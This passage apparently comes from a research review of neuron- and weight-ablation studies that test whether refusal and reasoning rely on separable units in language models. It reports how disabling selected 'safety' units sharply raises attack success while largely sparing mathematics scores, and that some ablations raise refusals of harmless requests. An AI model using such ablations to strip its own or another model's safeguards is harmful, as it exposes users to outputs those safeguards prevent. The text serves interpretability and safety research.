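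Chen and colleagues also tested the link between safety and helpfulness directly. They took about 15,000 neurons that ranked highly for both and copied their activations from a model trained to be helpful into one trained to be safe. The second model became more helpful and less safe in all three model families. They did not run a similar test for reasoning. They checked general ability by measuring how well the models predicted Wikipedia text, and a model could get much worse at algebra without failing that check.

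Chen and colleagues and Yan and colleagues can both be right, because they used different criteria to select neurons. Yan and colleagues selected neurons that become more active when a request is openly malicious, then measured the effect of switching them off. Chen and colleagues selected neurons that change during preference training. A neuron could be essential for arithmetic but unchanged by that training, in which case it would not appear among Chen and colleagues' reasoning neurons.

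The reasoning data are a further weakness. One of the two sets has only 984 examples. Chen and colleagues blamed a similarly small safety set for odd results in Gemma, so the reasoning rankings may have the same problem. The other set comes from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites, where people may prefer an answer for many reasons besides the quality of its reasoning.

### Disabling safety units with little effect on mathematics

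The more direct challenge to Yan and colleagues is another ablation, by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*. They looked for units that strongly affect a model's internal state on every harmful request in a sample. Their units are single rows or columns of weight matrices, mostly in the attention heads. They disabled about 0.5% of all units in three chat models.

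| Model | Attack success, before → after | GSM8K, undamaged | GSM8K, random units disabled | GSM8K, safety units disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 4.2% → 87.2% | 24.8% | 22.7% | 21.9% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 19.0% → 82.8% | 75.9% | 73.6% | 72.4% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 36.7% → 86.5% | 43.6% | 43.6% | 42.1% |

Safety collapsed, but disabling the safety units lowered mathematics scores by only 0.8 to 1.5 points more than disabling random units did. Differences that small could easily be due to chance. Yan and colleagues found a corresponding difference of 10.87 points.

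The results may disagree partly because random damage lowered mathematics accuracy by 7.32 points in Yan and colleagues' experiment but by at most 2.3 points here. Either Yan and colleagues did more damage, or their models and tests were more sensitive to it. They tested mathematics with simple arithmetic problems and with the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. The competition problems need much longer chains of reasoning than GSM8K does, so a damaged model has more chances to make a mistake.

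The models also differ, as Zhao and colleagues tested ordinary chat models, whereas Qwen3-4B can write long reasoning traces. Training on such traces might make refusal and mathematics share more neurons. Applying both selection methods to the same model, with the same mathematics test, would show which of these differences matters.

### Losing the wording of a refusal

The safety results in the table may exaggerate how harmful the models became. Zhao and colleagues judged answers by keywords. The original version of the method they used counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack.

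*Perturbation Probing* (Liu, Li and Wu, 2026) shows that such a measure can be badly misleading. It identifies 50 of the roughly 350,000 feed-forward neurons in Qwen3-4B that strongly affect whether the model's first word belongs to a refusal. Disabling them reduced the model's preference for opening with a refusal by 64%, while disabling random neurons in the same layers changed it by 0.2%. Disabling the 50 neurons changed the form of the response to 80% of 520 harmful requests, but in most of these cases the model replaced an apology with a warning that the request was illegal or unethical. Only three responses complied, all with disclaimers.

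Liu and colleagues tested the same ablation on a smaller set of prompts, judged each answer by its first 60 tokens, and counted 12 of 14 refusals as turned into compliance. The prompts were different, but the gap between 12 in 14 and 3 in 520 is so large that the judging method probably accounts for much of it.

*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) reports a similar result in models that process images as well as text. Disabling safety neurons in seven models changed accuracy on MMLU, the broad knowledge test, by at most 0.3 points. But in some of the ten models that the study tested for safety, disabling these neurons again mainly removed the standard wording of refusals, and an ablation that removes only a phrase would not be expected to stop a model from reasoning.

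This objection is weaker against Zhang and colleagues, whose judge did not rely on stock phrases. Their ablation of Gemma4-12B suggests that refusal can fail without much loss of mathematical ability, at least in that model.

### Training can change the overlap

The amount of overlap may depend on how developers trained the model. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) applied Wei and colleagues' method, which removes safety neurons but spares those that matter for harmless prompts, to models with and without a new form of safety training. In the newly trained models, attack success passed 85% only after accuracy on harmless tasks had fallen by about 19%. Breaking the safety of the original models reduced accuracy far less. The new training may have made refusal depend on units that other tasks also use. It may also have given refusal so many backups that an attacker has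 to damage most of the model to stop it.

Zhao and colleagues also found signs of overlap, even though their ablation left mathematical performance mostly intact. Some of their safety units were also important when the models read Wikipedia text. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K raised its attack success rate from 0% to 41%. The rate rose to 38% when they first strengthened all the safety units, and to 26% when they first strengthened only those that did not overlap with the Wikipedia units. They think there were too few non-overlapping units to prevent the rise fully.

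The apparent conflict with their own ablation may arise because the experiments measure different things. A unit can affect the model's internal state on ordinary text without being necessary for a correct answer, because other units may make up for its loss. Training on mathematics can still alter that unit and weaken refusal as a side effect.

### Whether any one model shows both halves

Testing for a double dissociation requires disabling reasoning units in one experiment and safety units in another, using the same model. Llama-2-7B-Chat comes closest to meeting this requirement, because Hu and colleagues disabled its reasoning heads and Zhao and colleagues disabled its safety units.

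| Units disabled in Llama-2-7B-Chat | Reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning heads (Hu and colleagues) | CommonsenseQA: 41.42% → 23.83% | Safe replies: 100.0% → 99.6% |
| Safety units (Zhao and colleagues) | GSM8K: 24.8% → 21.9% | Attack success: 4.2% → 87.2% |

If these figures measured the same two abilities throughout, they would show a clear double dissociation, with refusal holding up much better than mathematics under one kind of damage and much worse under the other. A single shared resource that mathematics needs more of than refusal does could not explain the second row.

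But the two studies used different tests, so nobody knows how the model without its safety units would do on CommonsenseQA, or how the model without its reasoning heads would do on GSM8K. Hu and colleagues had no random control, and the rise in attack success may partly reflect lost wording. Both studies measured safety only with openly harmful requests.

There is less evidence for other models. Gemma4-12B refused less without losing much mathematical ability, but no published study has disabled its reasoning units and measured refusal. Li and colleagues pruned reasoning weights from two distilled models but did not report how well the pruned models reasoned. Liu and colleagues looked for safety neurons and mathematics neurons in Qwen3-4B, but disabling the mathematics neurons had no effect on the behaviour they measured, so the test could not show whether refusal survives a loss of reasoning.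 Yan and colleagues found that safety and mathematical performance fell together.

No experiment has therefore yet shown a double dissociation between reasoning and refusal in a single model. The results for Llama-2-7B-Chat make one plausible for commonsense questions and blunt requests. Running both ablations on that model with the same questions, requests and random controls would be a fairly small experiment.

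## Do the selected units carry reasoning and nothing else?

Even if researchers ran both ablations on one model with the same questions and requests, the result would depend on how they chose the units. The test needs units that the model uses for reasoning and for little else. If the units also help it parse a question or write a sentence, disabling them impairs the model more generally, and a fall in reasoning scores doesn't show that the model has lost reasoning in particular.

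### What each score measures

The scores that researchers have used to choose units measure quite different things.

| Score | What a high score means | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | A classifier can tell right answers from wrong ones using the unit's output | Hu and colleagues |
| Set difference | The unit ranks high on the target data but not on the comparison data | Li and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues |
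| Activation contrast | The unit is more active on one kind of text than on another | Yan and colleagues |
| Measured effect | Switching the unit off changes the model's internal state or its answers | Yin and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues |

A probe can find information in a unit's output that the model never uses, because the probe learns its own weights for reading that output and the model's later layers have different ones. Suppose one attention head outputs a number that is high whenever the answer is right, but every later layer multiplies that number by zero. Another head copies the word "milk" to the end of the question, and the model may be unable to answer without it. A probe for correctness could read the first head perfectly and would find nothing in the second, so ranking the heads by probe accuracy would put the useless one first. Probe accuracy also ignores direction, because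 a head that pushes the model towards wrong answers can be as easy to read as one that pushes it towards right ones.

An activation contrast has the same weakness. A neuron may be more active on mathematics problems just because they contain digits, even if the model doesn't need that neuron to solve them.

The weights that a set difference selects depend heavily on the comparison data. Li and colleagues' rule spares weights that reasoning shares with refusal, but it can still remove weights that reasoning shares with spelling or translation.

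Switching units off gives the most direct evidence. Yin and colleagues disabled attention heads one at a time and measured how each change affected the probe's refusal score and the share of harmful answers. In a separate experiment, Yan and colleagues looked for attention heads that attend strongly to the empty reasoning section a model has when its thinking is off, then intervened on those heads to confirm that they support refusal. But testing units one at a time can miss those that matter only in combination.

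### An audit of the scores

*Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) compares seven ways of scoring units, which are rows of weight matrices in both attention heads and feed-forward blocks. The researchers used the scores to choose a group of rows, then set them all to zero at once. They did not retrain the model, so any change came from removing those rows.

For each score, they removed the lowest-scoring rows in one test and the highest-scoring rows in another. They measured the damage by perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely tokens. If a score is good, removing the lowest-scoring rows should do little damage and removing the highest-scoring rows should do a lot. The next table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B with 30% of rows removed. The last column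 shows how well the rankings from 8 and 128 sample texts agreed, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Score | Perplexity, lowest removed | Perplexity, highest removed | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean activation | 139,874 | 930,749 | 0.994 |
| Wanda, adapted to rows | 360,083 | 976,078 | 0.9998 |
| Relevance propagation | 830 | 8,320,000 | 0.913 |
| Integrated gradients | 98 | 1,400,000 | 0.965 |
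| Last two combined | 66 | 1,540,000 | 0.945 |

Relevance propagation and integrated gradients are attribution methods, which estimate how much each unit contributed to a particular output. Relevance propagation starts from the output and divides the credit among the units, layer by layer. Integrated gradients add up how sensitive the output is to a unit as the unit's value moves from a baseline to its actual value.

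The attribution methods were far better at finding rows the model could do without. Mean activation and Wanda produced almost the same ranking whichever texts they used, but the rows they rated least important were vital. Repeating Hu and colleagues' selection of heads with new questions would therefore help rule out noise, but it would not show that the heads matter.

Sun and colleagues designed Wanda to compare single weights within a row, and it works well for that. Eswar and colleagues combined the scores in each row and ranked all the rows in the model together, so their poor result for Wanda is weaker evidence about the single weights that Li and colleagues removed.

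Relevance propagation also did less well than it appears to in the table. When Eswar and colleagues removed the same numbers of random rows from the same layers, perplexity was 459, lower than the 830 for the rows relevance propagation had picked. In this test, its advantage over mean activation seems to have come from choosing the right layers. Integrated gradients passed the same check easily, with a perplexity of 98 against 1,301 for random rows.

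### Many sets of units can have the same effect

Eswar and colleagues then looked for rows that affect refusal. On matched harmful and harmless prompts, they estimated how much each row favoured words that open a compliant answer, such as "Sure", over words that open a refusal, such as "Unfortunately". They picked rows that did this more on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, lowered the scores of any that matter for ordinary text, and set the top few per cent to zero. Removing these rows should make a model refuse more.

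In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the same kind of ablation raised or lowered refusals of hateful prompts depending only on the score used to choose the rows. Refusals rose from about 49% to 81% when the rows were chosen by relevance propagation, but fell to 12% when they were chosen by mean activation. The choice of score could easily have contributed to the opposite results that Li and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues found in different models.

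Relevance propagation and integrated gradients both raised refusal, although their top-1% lists shared only 3 to 6% of their rows. Eswar and colleagues conclude that many different sets of rows are sufficient to produce the effect, and do not claim any one set is necessary or unique. The same may be true of reasoning, in which case the heads that Hu and colleagues disabled could be one of many sets whose loss lowers commonsense scores.

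Eswar and colleagues call their rows "specific" because removing random rows in the same layers does not have the same effect. But the selected rows can also affect other behaviour. Removing those for hate and crime lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, by 22 to 34 percentage points. It also raised the refusal rate for harmless requests in a difficult over-refusal test from 30% to between 57% and 88%.

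### Neurons that differ between right and wrong reasoning

Dong, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons*, selected feed-forward neurons by comparing a model's successes with its failures. They sampled several reasoning traces for the same problem and paired traces that reached the right answer with traces that did not. Each neuron's score was

average activation in correct traces − average activation in incorrect traces.

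They kept only neurons whose average was positive in one group and negative in the other, then took the 50 with the largest differences, about 0.03% of the total. Both traces in a pair respond to the same problem, so the topic cannot explain the difference.

Dong and colleagues also tried a probe, which could predict whether an answer was correct from activations at the last token of the trace. But they found the probe's weights unreliable for choosing neurons. The probe took 131,072 activations as input, and they had only 120 traces, all from one mathematics competition. With so many more inputs than examples, many different sets of weights fit the data equally well, so a large weight is poor evidence that a neuron matters.

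They steered the selected neurons instead of switching them off, adding a small amount to each neuron's activation in the direction associated with correct answers. They did this only on problems where a separate classifier predicted that the model would fail. The model was Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B, and the two hardest tests came from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME).

| | AIME 2024, correct out of 23 | AIME 2025, correct out of 22 |
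|---|---|---|
| No steering | 11 | 9 |
| Random neurons steered | 8 | 6 |
| Neurons chosen by probe | 10 | 11 |
| Neurons chosen by correctness contrast | 14 | 12 |

The gains are over 13 percentage points on each test, but they amount to three problems. On GSM8K, which has 1,319 problems, accuracy rose from 88.3% to 89.1%. The evidence is stronger when taken together, since accuracy improved on all ten benchmarks. Neurons selected on AIME problems also raised the score on one coding test from 77.2% to 80.5%.

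Dong and colleagues infer that the neurons capture reasoning that is not tied to one task. But they used ten benchmarks that all test mathematics or programming, and did not check whether steering affects factual recall, translation or refusal. A neuron that stops the model from repeating itself might improve any long answer, whether or not it contains reasoning. The study also doesn't show whether the model needs these neurons, because increasing a neuron's activity can help even if the model would manage without it.

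These neurons would still be good candidates for a refusal experiment. Researchers would first have to show that switching them off lowers reasoning scores without affecting unrelated abilities.

### Neurons that several tasks share

*Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* (2026) shows why unrelated abilities matter. Li, Pang and colleagues, a different team from the Li and colleagues who pruned reasoning weights, looked for neurons that help a model with a task and neurons that hinder it. The four tasks were recognising names, dividing sentences into phrases, judging sentiment, and answering questions from CommonsenseQA, the test that Hu and colleagues used.

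All four tasks were multiple-choice with four options. Li, Pang and colleagues asked each question three times, with the options in a different order each time, to reduce the effect of lucky guesses. They used integrated gradients to estimate how each feed-forward neuron affected the probability of the correct option. To impair performance on a task, they set helpful neurons to zero and doubled the activation of harmful ones, changing 100 neurons in total.

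In Llama-2-7B, this reduced commonsense accuracy from 56% to about 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Changing 100 random neurons had almost no effect. On this evidence alone, the selected neurons look like commonsense reasoning neurons.

But many of the neurons were listed for more than one task. When Li, Pang and colleagues interfered with 100 of these shared neurons, accuracy fell by 32% of its starting value on commonsense questions, 32% on dividing sentences, 43% on names and 47% on sentiment. The shared neurons may contribute to something all four tasks need, such as understanding the instructions or choosing a letter from a list. An ablation that destroyed the ability to choose a letter would lower scores on any multiple-choice reasoning test without affecting refusal, which doesn't involve choosing a letter.

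After excluding the shared neurons, Li, Pang and colleagues found that the rest mainly affected their own task. So reasonably specific neurons exist, but finding them required scores for several tasks. Some neurons had opposite roles in different tasks, and changes that improved commonsense reasoning could make sentiment judgments worse.

### Neurons that all language depends on

A model cannot write without certain neurons. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, searched for such neurons in 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They added random noise to a model's input 100 times and ranked neurons by how much their activations changed. They then switched neurons off one by one, starting with the highest-ranked, until perplexity was at least ten times its normal value.

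Between 3 and 45 neurons were enough, depending on the model. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, switching off seven neurons reduced accuracy on a mathematics benchmark from 44% to zero. Accuracy also fell to zero on tests of programming, factual knowledge, following instructions and graduate-level science. The science test is multiple-choice with four options, so random guessing should score about 25%. A score of zero suggests the model was no longer giving readable answers.

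The neurons had this effect only when switched off together. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, switching off all four critical neurons raised perplexity from about 13 to 386,563, but switching off any three raised it to 30 at most. Disabling any one barely affected the model, so scoring units one at a time would badly underestimate the importance of these neurons.

A researcher could easily mistake such neurons for reasoning neurons. Suppose the researcher disables a set that happens to include all four. The model fails every reasoning question. When asked how to make a bomb, it produces unrelated syllables, which a safety classifier marks as safe. The results table would then show that the model had lost its reasoning but kept its safety behaviour, even though it could no longer refuse.

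Complete collapse is unlikely to explain Hu and colleagues' result. They disabled attention heads, whereas the critical neurons are mostly in the last step of the feed-forward blocks. Two of their three damaged models also still scored well above chance. Li and colleagues' pruned models are harder to judge without reasoning scores or sample answers. Their set difference should offer some protection, because a weight that all language depends on ought to rank highly on safety data too, and so be spared from pruning. If the pattern in Llama-3.2 holds in other models, keeping even one member of a critical set could prevent the collapse.

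A random control would not reveal the problem. If an experimenter disabled 1% of a model's neurons at random, the chance of including four particular ones would be about

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1 in 100 million.

Disabling the targeted neurons could do much more damage than disabling random ones even if the targeted neurons also served functions other than reasoning. Testing the damaged model on simple tasks, such as completing a nursery rhyme or naming the capital of France, would reveal this wider damage, as would reading a few of its refusals.

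### Matching a random control

A random control is still necessary. For a fair comparison, the random units should match the selected ones in number, in layer and in how much disturbance switching them off causes.

Random sets of heads are easy to match to the selected heads by number and layer. If six of Hu and colleagues' 35 heads were in the fourth layer, each random set should also include six from that layer.

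Switching off more active units disturbs the model more, even if those units carry nothing useful. For example, the selected heads might usually add five times as much to the residual stream as the random heads they are compared with. Researchers can control for this by choosing random heads with similar average output. They can also disturb the model by the same amount in the same place, but in a meaningless direction.

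Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, used the second approach on a model that classifies images. MambaVision contains attention blocks and blocks of another type, called Mamba, which process an image as a sequence. Kousar and Zia replaced a block's output with its average over 256 images and recorded how this changed the numbers passing through the network. For the control, they added the same changes in shuffled order. If the real ablation changes three numbers by 3, 0 and −4, the shuffled control might change them by −4, 3 and 0. The overall size is the same in both cases:

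√(3² + 0² + 4²) = 5.

The shuffled change no longer corresponds to what the block computed. If it does as much harm as the real ablation, the harm comes mostly from disturbing the network at that point, not from removing what the block computed.

In the smallest version of MambaVision, removing the output of the attention block that looked most important lowered accuracy on 50,000 images by 1.13 percentage points. The shuffled controls lowered it by 1.29 points on average, and a second control, which kept each change in place but randomly reversed some of the signs, lowered it by 1.35 points. The model was therefore easily disrupted at that position, and the block's own content made no detectable difference.

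Kousar and Zia also tested two image models that use only attention, to check that the shuffled controls don't always match the real ablation. In these models, removing some blocks did clearly more harm than the shuffled controls, by up to 4.2 points in one model and 1.0 in the other. The method can therefore detect content when a block's contribution matters.

Removing all six attention blocks together lowered MambaVision's accuracy by 20.6 points, compared with 7.8 for the harsher of two shuffled controls. The blocks carried important content as a group, which testing the most damaging one alone had not shown. A control for a set of reasoning heads should therefore disturb the whole set at once.

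These figures come from image classifiers, and language models may not have the same fragile positions. The method would transfer easily to language models, though. For Hu and colleagues' models, researchers could record what the 35 heads normally add to the residual stream, shuffle the values that removing the heads would subtract, and subtract the shuffled values instead.

### Reading the target against the spread

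Comparing against only one random control can be misleading. Using one shuffle, Kousar and Zia first estimated that removing one block in a comparison model did 1.65 points more harm than its shuffled control. With ten shuffles, the estimate fell to 0.32, because the harm from different shuffles of the same block varied widely. In the largest MambaVision model, three blocks that seemed to carry important content after one shuffle no longer did after ten.

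Averaging many draws gives a better estimate of what random damage usually does, but we also need to know how much the results vary. Suppose disabling the chosen heads lowers reasoning accuracy to 24%, while disabling random sets leaves it at 33% on average. If the random results range from 31% to 35%, the chosen heads are clearly unusual, but if they range from 20% to 45%, some random sets do more damage than the chosen one.

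A simple calculation expresses this as a probability:

p = (1 + number of random sets that do at least as much damage) / (1 + number of random sets).

The p-value is roughly how often a random set would do as much damage as the chosen one by luck. If none of 19 random sets does as much damage, p is 1/20, or 5%. With three random sets, p cannot be lower than 25%. Eswar and colleagues used only three, but for prompts about crime the chosen rows produced 93% refusals and the best random set produced 36%, so more draws would hardly have changed the conclusion. The calculation is fair only if researchers measure the damage on questions they did not use to choose the units.

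In a study of refusal, every random set of neurons also needs a safety score. If switching off random sets produced the same fall in refusal, the fall would be a side effect of damaging the model.

### Which checks the safety experiments report

| Study | Random control | Matched for | Reasoning measured after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | None | None | Commonsense questions |
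| Li and colleagues | Random 20% of weights | No matching described | Not reported |
| Yan and colleagues | Random neurons | Number | Mathematics |
| Zhang and colleagues | Random rows and columns | Number and layer | Mathematics, in Gemma |

Zhang and colleagues have the best control, and their mathematics test also checks unrelated abilities. But they chose the units for how far each one moves the model's internal state, so random units from the same layers will usually move it less. A size-matched control would show whether an equally large disturbance in those layers also produces harmful answers. That disturbance would have to be very damaging to explain Gemma's jump from 8% to 52%, yet leave the model's mathematics intact.

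The variation between random draws matters more for Yan and colleagues. Switching off the safety neurons lowered mathematics accuracy by 18 points, while switching off randomly chosen neurons lowered it by 7. If another random draw could easily have lowered it by 15, most of their evidence that safety and mathematics share neurons would disappear.

Hu and colleagues' experiment would be the easiest to repeat with full controls. A researcher would draw 99 random sets of 35 heads, matched by layer and output size, and run the same two tests on each set, using a fairly small model.

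## What else changes when units are switched off

A comparison with randomly chosen units can show that the selected units matter more than others, but not how switching them off affected the rest of the network. Other units may have compensated, or the model may now write so poorly that the safety score no longer measures refusal. The size of either effect depends partly on what the experimenter uses to replace the units' output.

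### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Hu and colleagues, Li and colleagues and Yan and colleagues all set weights or neurons to zero. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value, since there is no reason to expect a unit's neutral state to be zero. The main alternatives are mean ablation, which replaces a unit's output with its average over a set of texts, and resample ablation, which replaces it with the unit's output on a different text.

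Suppose a unit outputs 6 on a harmful request and 4 on a harmless one with matching wording. Its average is 5, and no text brings it below 3. The three methods would change its output on the harmful request as follows:

| Method | New output | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | −6 |
| Mean ablation | 5 | −1 |
| Resample ablation, using the harmless request | 4 | −2 |

The unit's output has a constant part, 5, and a part that depends on the request, which is +1 here. Mean ablation removes only the part that depends on the request. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, explains that zero ablation removes both parts, so the study treats a large effect from zeroing a head as evidence only that the model needs the head's complete output.

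Later layers may rely on the constant part. For example, a neuron might subtract 5 from the unit's output and treat a positive result as a sign of harm. The result is normally +1 or −1, and never less than −2. Zeroing the unit makes it −5 on every request. No input could have produced that value, so training never shaped the neuron's response to it. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, warn that an ablation can put a whole network in a state no input could produce, and that the model may then behave erratically.

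The alternatives reduce this problem without removing it. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that mean ablation can also push activations outside their normal range. If the unit above only output 4 or 6, its mean of 5 would be a value it never produces. Resampling uses a value the unit did produce, but on another text, so it may be inconsistent with the network's other activations.

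Zero ablation and mean ablation sometimes have similar effects. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), zeroing five attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B lowered its GSM8K score by 40.6 points, and mean ablation of the same heads lowered it by 36.3. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the two methods on tests of grammar in seven models. The drops in accuracy correlated at 0.988 or higher in five of them, but at only 0.77 in Gemma and 0.54 in GPT-2. In those five models, the average activation was close to zero, so both methods replaced activations with nearly the same value. GPT-2's averages were often far from zero. Nobody has compared the two methods on the early heads that Hu and colleagues disabled, but repeating their ablation with means would be simple.

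### Self-repair

Ablation can also understate what a unit does, because later parts of the network may offset its loss. To measure this self-repair, Rushing and Nanda compared two quantities. A head's direct effect is the amount its output by itself adds to the model's score for the correct next token. (The model turns these scores, called logits, into probabilities at the very end.) They compared it with the change in that score when they ablated the head. If nothing later in the network reacted to the loss, the score would fall by exactly the direct effect. So

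self-repair = change in the score − change in the head's direct effect.

For a head with a direct effect of 0.5 whose ablation lowers the score by only 0.2, this gives −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda resampled attention heads one at a time in models from several families, using up to a million tokens of ordinary text. For many heads in the later layers, the model showed self-repair, meaning that other components compensated for the loss of the head. The compensation was usually partial and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens it exceeded the head's original effect, so the model did better without the head.

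Some of this comes from normalisation. Before computing its final scores, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's overall size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything left in the stream counts for more. If S is the divisor before the ablation and S′ the divisor after it, then

change in the score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

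With an original score of 10, a direct effect of 0.5 and a ratio S/S′ of 1.02, the change is

0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31.

A 2% change in the divisor has restored 0.19 of the lost 0.5, although the other units behave as before. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that normalisation accounts for up to about 30% of self-repair on average, but elsewhere they give the 30% as a share of the head's direct effect, which is a different quantity. Zeroing produced the effect most reliably. For one head, on the tokens where the head mattered most, the divisor shrank every time under zeroing and 91% of the time under resampling. Zeroing another head sometimes raised the correct token's score, even though the head's own contribution to that score had been positive.

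Another part of self-repair comes from neurons that normally cancel some of a head's effect. Suppose a head adds 1 to the score, and a later neuron that reads the head's output subtracts 0.7. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found that a small number of neurons often did much of the repair on a given token, but which neurons did so varied between tokens. They also speculated that several heads can do the same job, with a later head doing it only if an earlier one has not. They thought self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation.

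### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the units that seem to compensate for an ablated unit were already counteracting it, like the neuron that subtracts 0.7, and that the ablation only leaves their effect unopposed. An ordinary before-and-after comparison can't distinguish this from a unit that switches on in response to damage, so Ahmad and colleagues varied how much of the signal they removed.

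Their models had to judge whether a statement was true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in one detail, such as the city in which a landmark stands. In each of four chat models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, they identified one or two "core" neurons that accounted for 53 to 57% of the model's preference for the right verdict. They then forced the core to take various values and recorded each as a dose:

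λ = 2(m − v) / Δ.

Here v is the value the experimenter imposes on the core, m is the midpoint between the core's normal values on the two statements, and Δ is the core's normal value on the partner minus its normal value on the statement itself. The dose is +1 if the core keeps its normal value, 0 if it is set to m, and −1 if it takes its normal value on the partner.

The unit from the earlier example shows where the usual methods fall on this scale. For the harmful request, m is 5 and Δ is 4 − 6 = −2.

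- Mean ablation sets v to 5, so the dose is 0 and the signal of harm is gone.
- Resampling from the harmless request sets v to 4, so the dose is −1 and the signal is reversed. Resampling from another harmful request might set v to 6, which changes nothing.
- Zero ablation gives a dose of 2 × 5 / (−2) = −5. The unit now signals harmlessness five times as strongly as it would on the harmless request.

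With any of these methods, the unit's normal values determine the dose, so the dose varies between pairs of prompts. In Ahmad and colleagues' data, even mean ablation gave doses of magnitude up to 5.1 on pairs where the core's two values were close together.

They found that a later unit's contribution to the right verdict, E, follows a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ.

The term "own" is what the unit contributes when the core carries no signal, and γ is the slope. In the undamaged model, where the dose λ is +1, a unit with an own contribution of 1 and a slope of −3 contributes 1 − 3 = −2, which counts against the right verdict. The same unit contributes 1 at a dose of 0 and 4 at a dose of −1. An experimenter who tested only one of these doses would conclude that the unit had started compensating for the damage, and would measure the repair as 3 at a dose of 0 or 6 at −1, even though the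 slope was already −3 before the damage.

Of 81 downstream directions (neurons or similarly small components later in the network), 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Ahmad and colleagues call the 52 with negative slopes counterweights. They call the other 16 relays, because these pass on the core's signal and weaken with it. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the directions' contributions at two new doses, explaining 65 to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. Slopes tended to be steeper for directions whose weights were better aligned with the core's output, which supports the claim that the slopes are a property of the trained network.

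This is good evidence against a sudden switch in the units Ahmad and colleagues tested. They chose those units because their outputs favoured or suppressed words such as "true" and "false", and they studied one task with a one-word answer. The line also holds only for doses between −1 and +1. Beyond −1 the response levels off, so the equation can't be used to predict the effect of zeroing the unit in the example. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that other units might be inactive until damage occurs. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, well below Rushing and Nanda's figure, but the two studies measured different units on different tasks.

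### What stable refusal can hide

Hu and colleagues' conclusion assumes that nothing else made up for the loss of the reasoning heads, which may not be true. Suppose a chatbot refuses whenever its score for refusing is higher than its score for complying. The reasoning heads add 3 to the gap between the scores, a component that counteracts them subtracts 2, and the rest of the network adds 4, for a total of 5. Disabling the heads also stops that component from subtracting anything, so the gap only falls to 4. The chatbot refuses both before and after, even though the heads were contributing 3.

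The heads' net effect on the gap was only 1, so refusal barely depended on them. But reasoning was one of the larger influences on the undamaged model's decision, and another part of the network counteracted it.

Self-repair is usually partial, so removing heads that strongly support refusal should still have some effect. A count of refusals may miss that effect, but the gap between the two scores should show it. How much repair to expect in Hu and colleagues' models is harder to predict, because they disabled about 35 early heads at once, while Rushing and Nanda removed single heads and found self-repair mostly in later layers. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that when refusal partly recovers after an ablation, the model may be releasing counterweights to its safety behaviour, but they have not tested this.

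Researchers can also search for the backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) disables the main units first, then looks for others whose removal now matters more than it did before. It tested this method on a small model, GPT-2, using a task for which earlier work had identified backup heads. Given one backup head and one other head, the method ranked the backup higher 94 to 97% of the time, depending on the replacement value. Ranking heads by the effect of removing each one alone did so 60 to 75% of the time. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the equivalent would be to disable the reasoning heads, then look for heads whose removal now affects refusal more than it did before.

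### Comparing lesions at equal severity

To show a double dissociation, researchers compare the effects of disabling reasoning units with the effects of disabling safety units. If disabling the safety units disrupts the model ten times as much overall, it will probably reduce refusal more, whichever units are involved. Disabling the same number of units in both cases doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, since some units matter far more than others.

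Saldaña Ulloa (2026), in *Reading Without a Reader*, measures severity by how far an ablation, or lesion, shifts the model's predictions of the next word. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, one common form of which is

KL = sum of p × ln(p / q) over all possible next words,

where p is a word's probability in the undamaged model and q its probability in the damaged one. If the undamaged model gives two words probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the damaged one gives both 0.5, then

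KL = 0.8 × ln(1.6) + 0.2 × ln(0.4) ≈ 0.19.

If the predictions do not change at all, the result is 0.

The study tested whether a language model can lose the ability to read but keep the ability to write, as some people do after a brain injury. "Reading" meant preferring the correct text to an alternative, and "writing" meant producing it. Saldaña Ulloa disabled one attention head, attention layer or feed-forward block at a time and calculated an index of how much more one ability declined than the other.

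Saldaña Ulloa withdrew this index after three versions failed in the same way. Each correlated between −0.88 and −0.97 with the total size of the lesion, so the lesions it marked as selective were just the largest ones. The damage was so uneven that a few extreme values dominated the comparison. In GPT-2, the largest loss of writing was over a hundred times the median. Using ranks instead of raw values removed the correlation with size, but then no lesion could stand out enough to pass the significance test.

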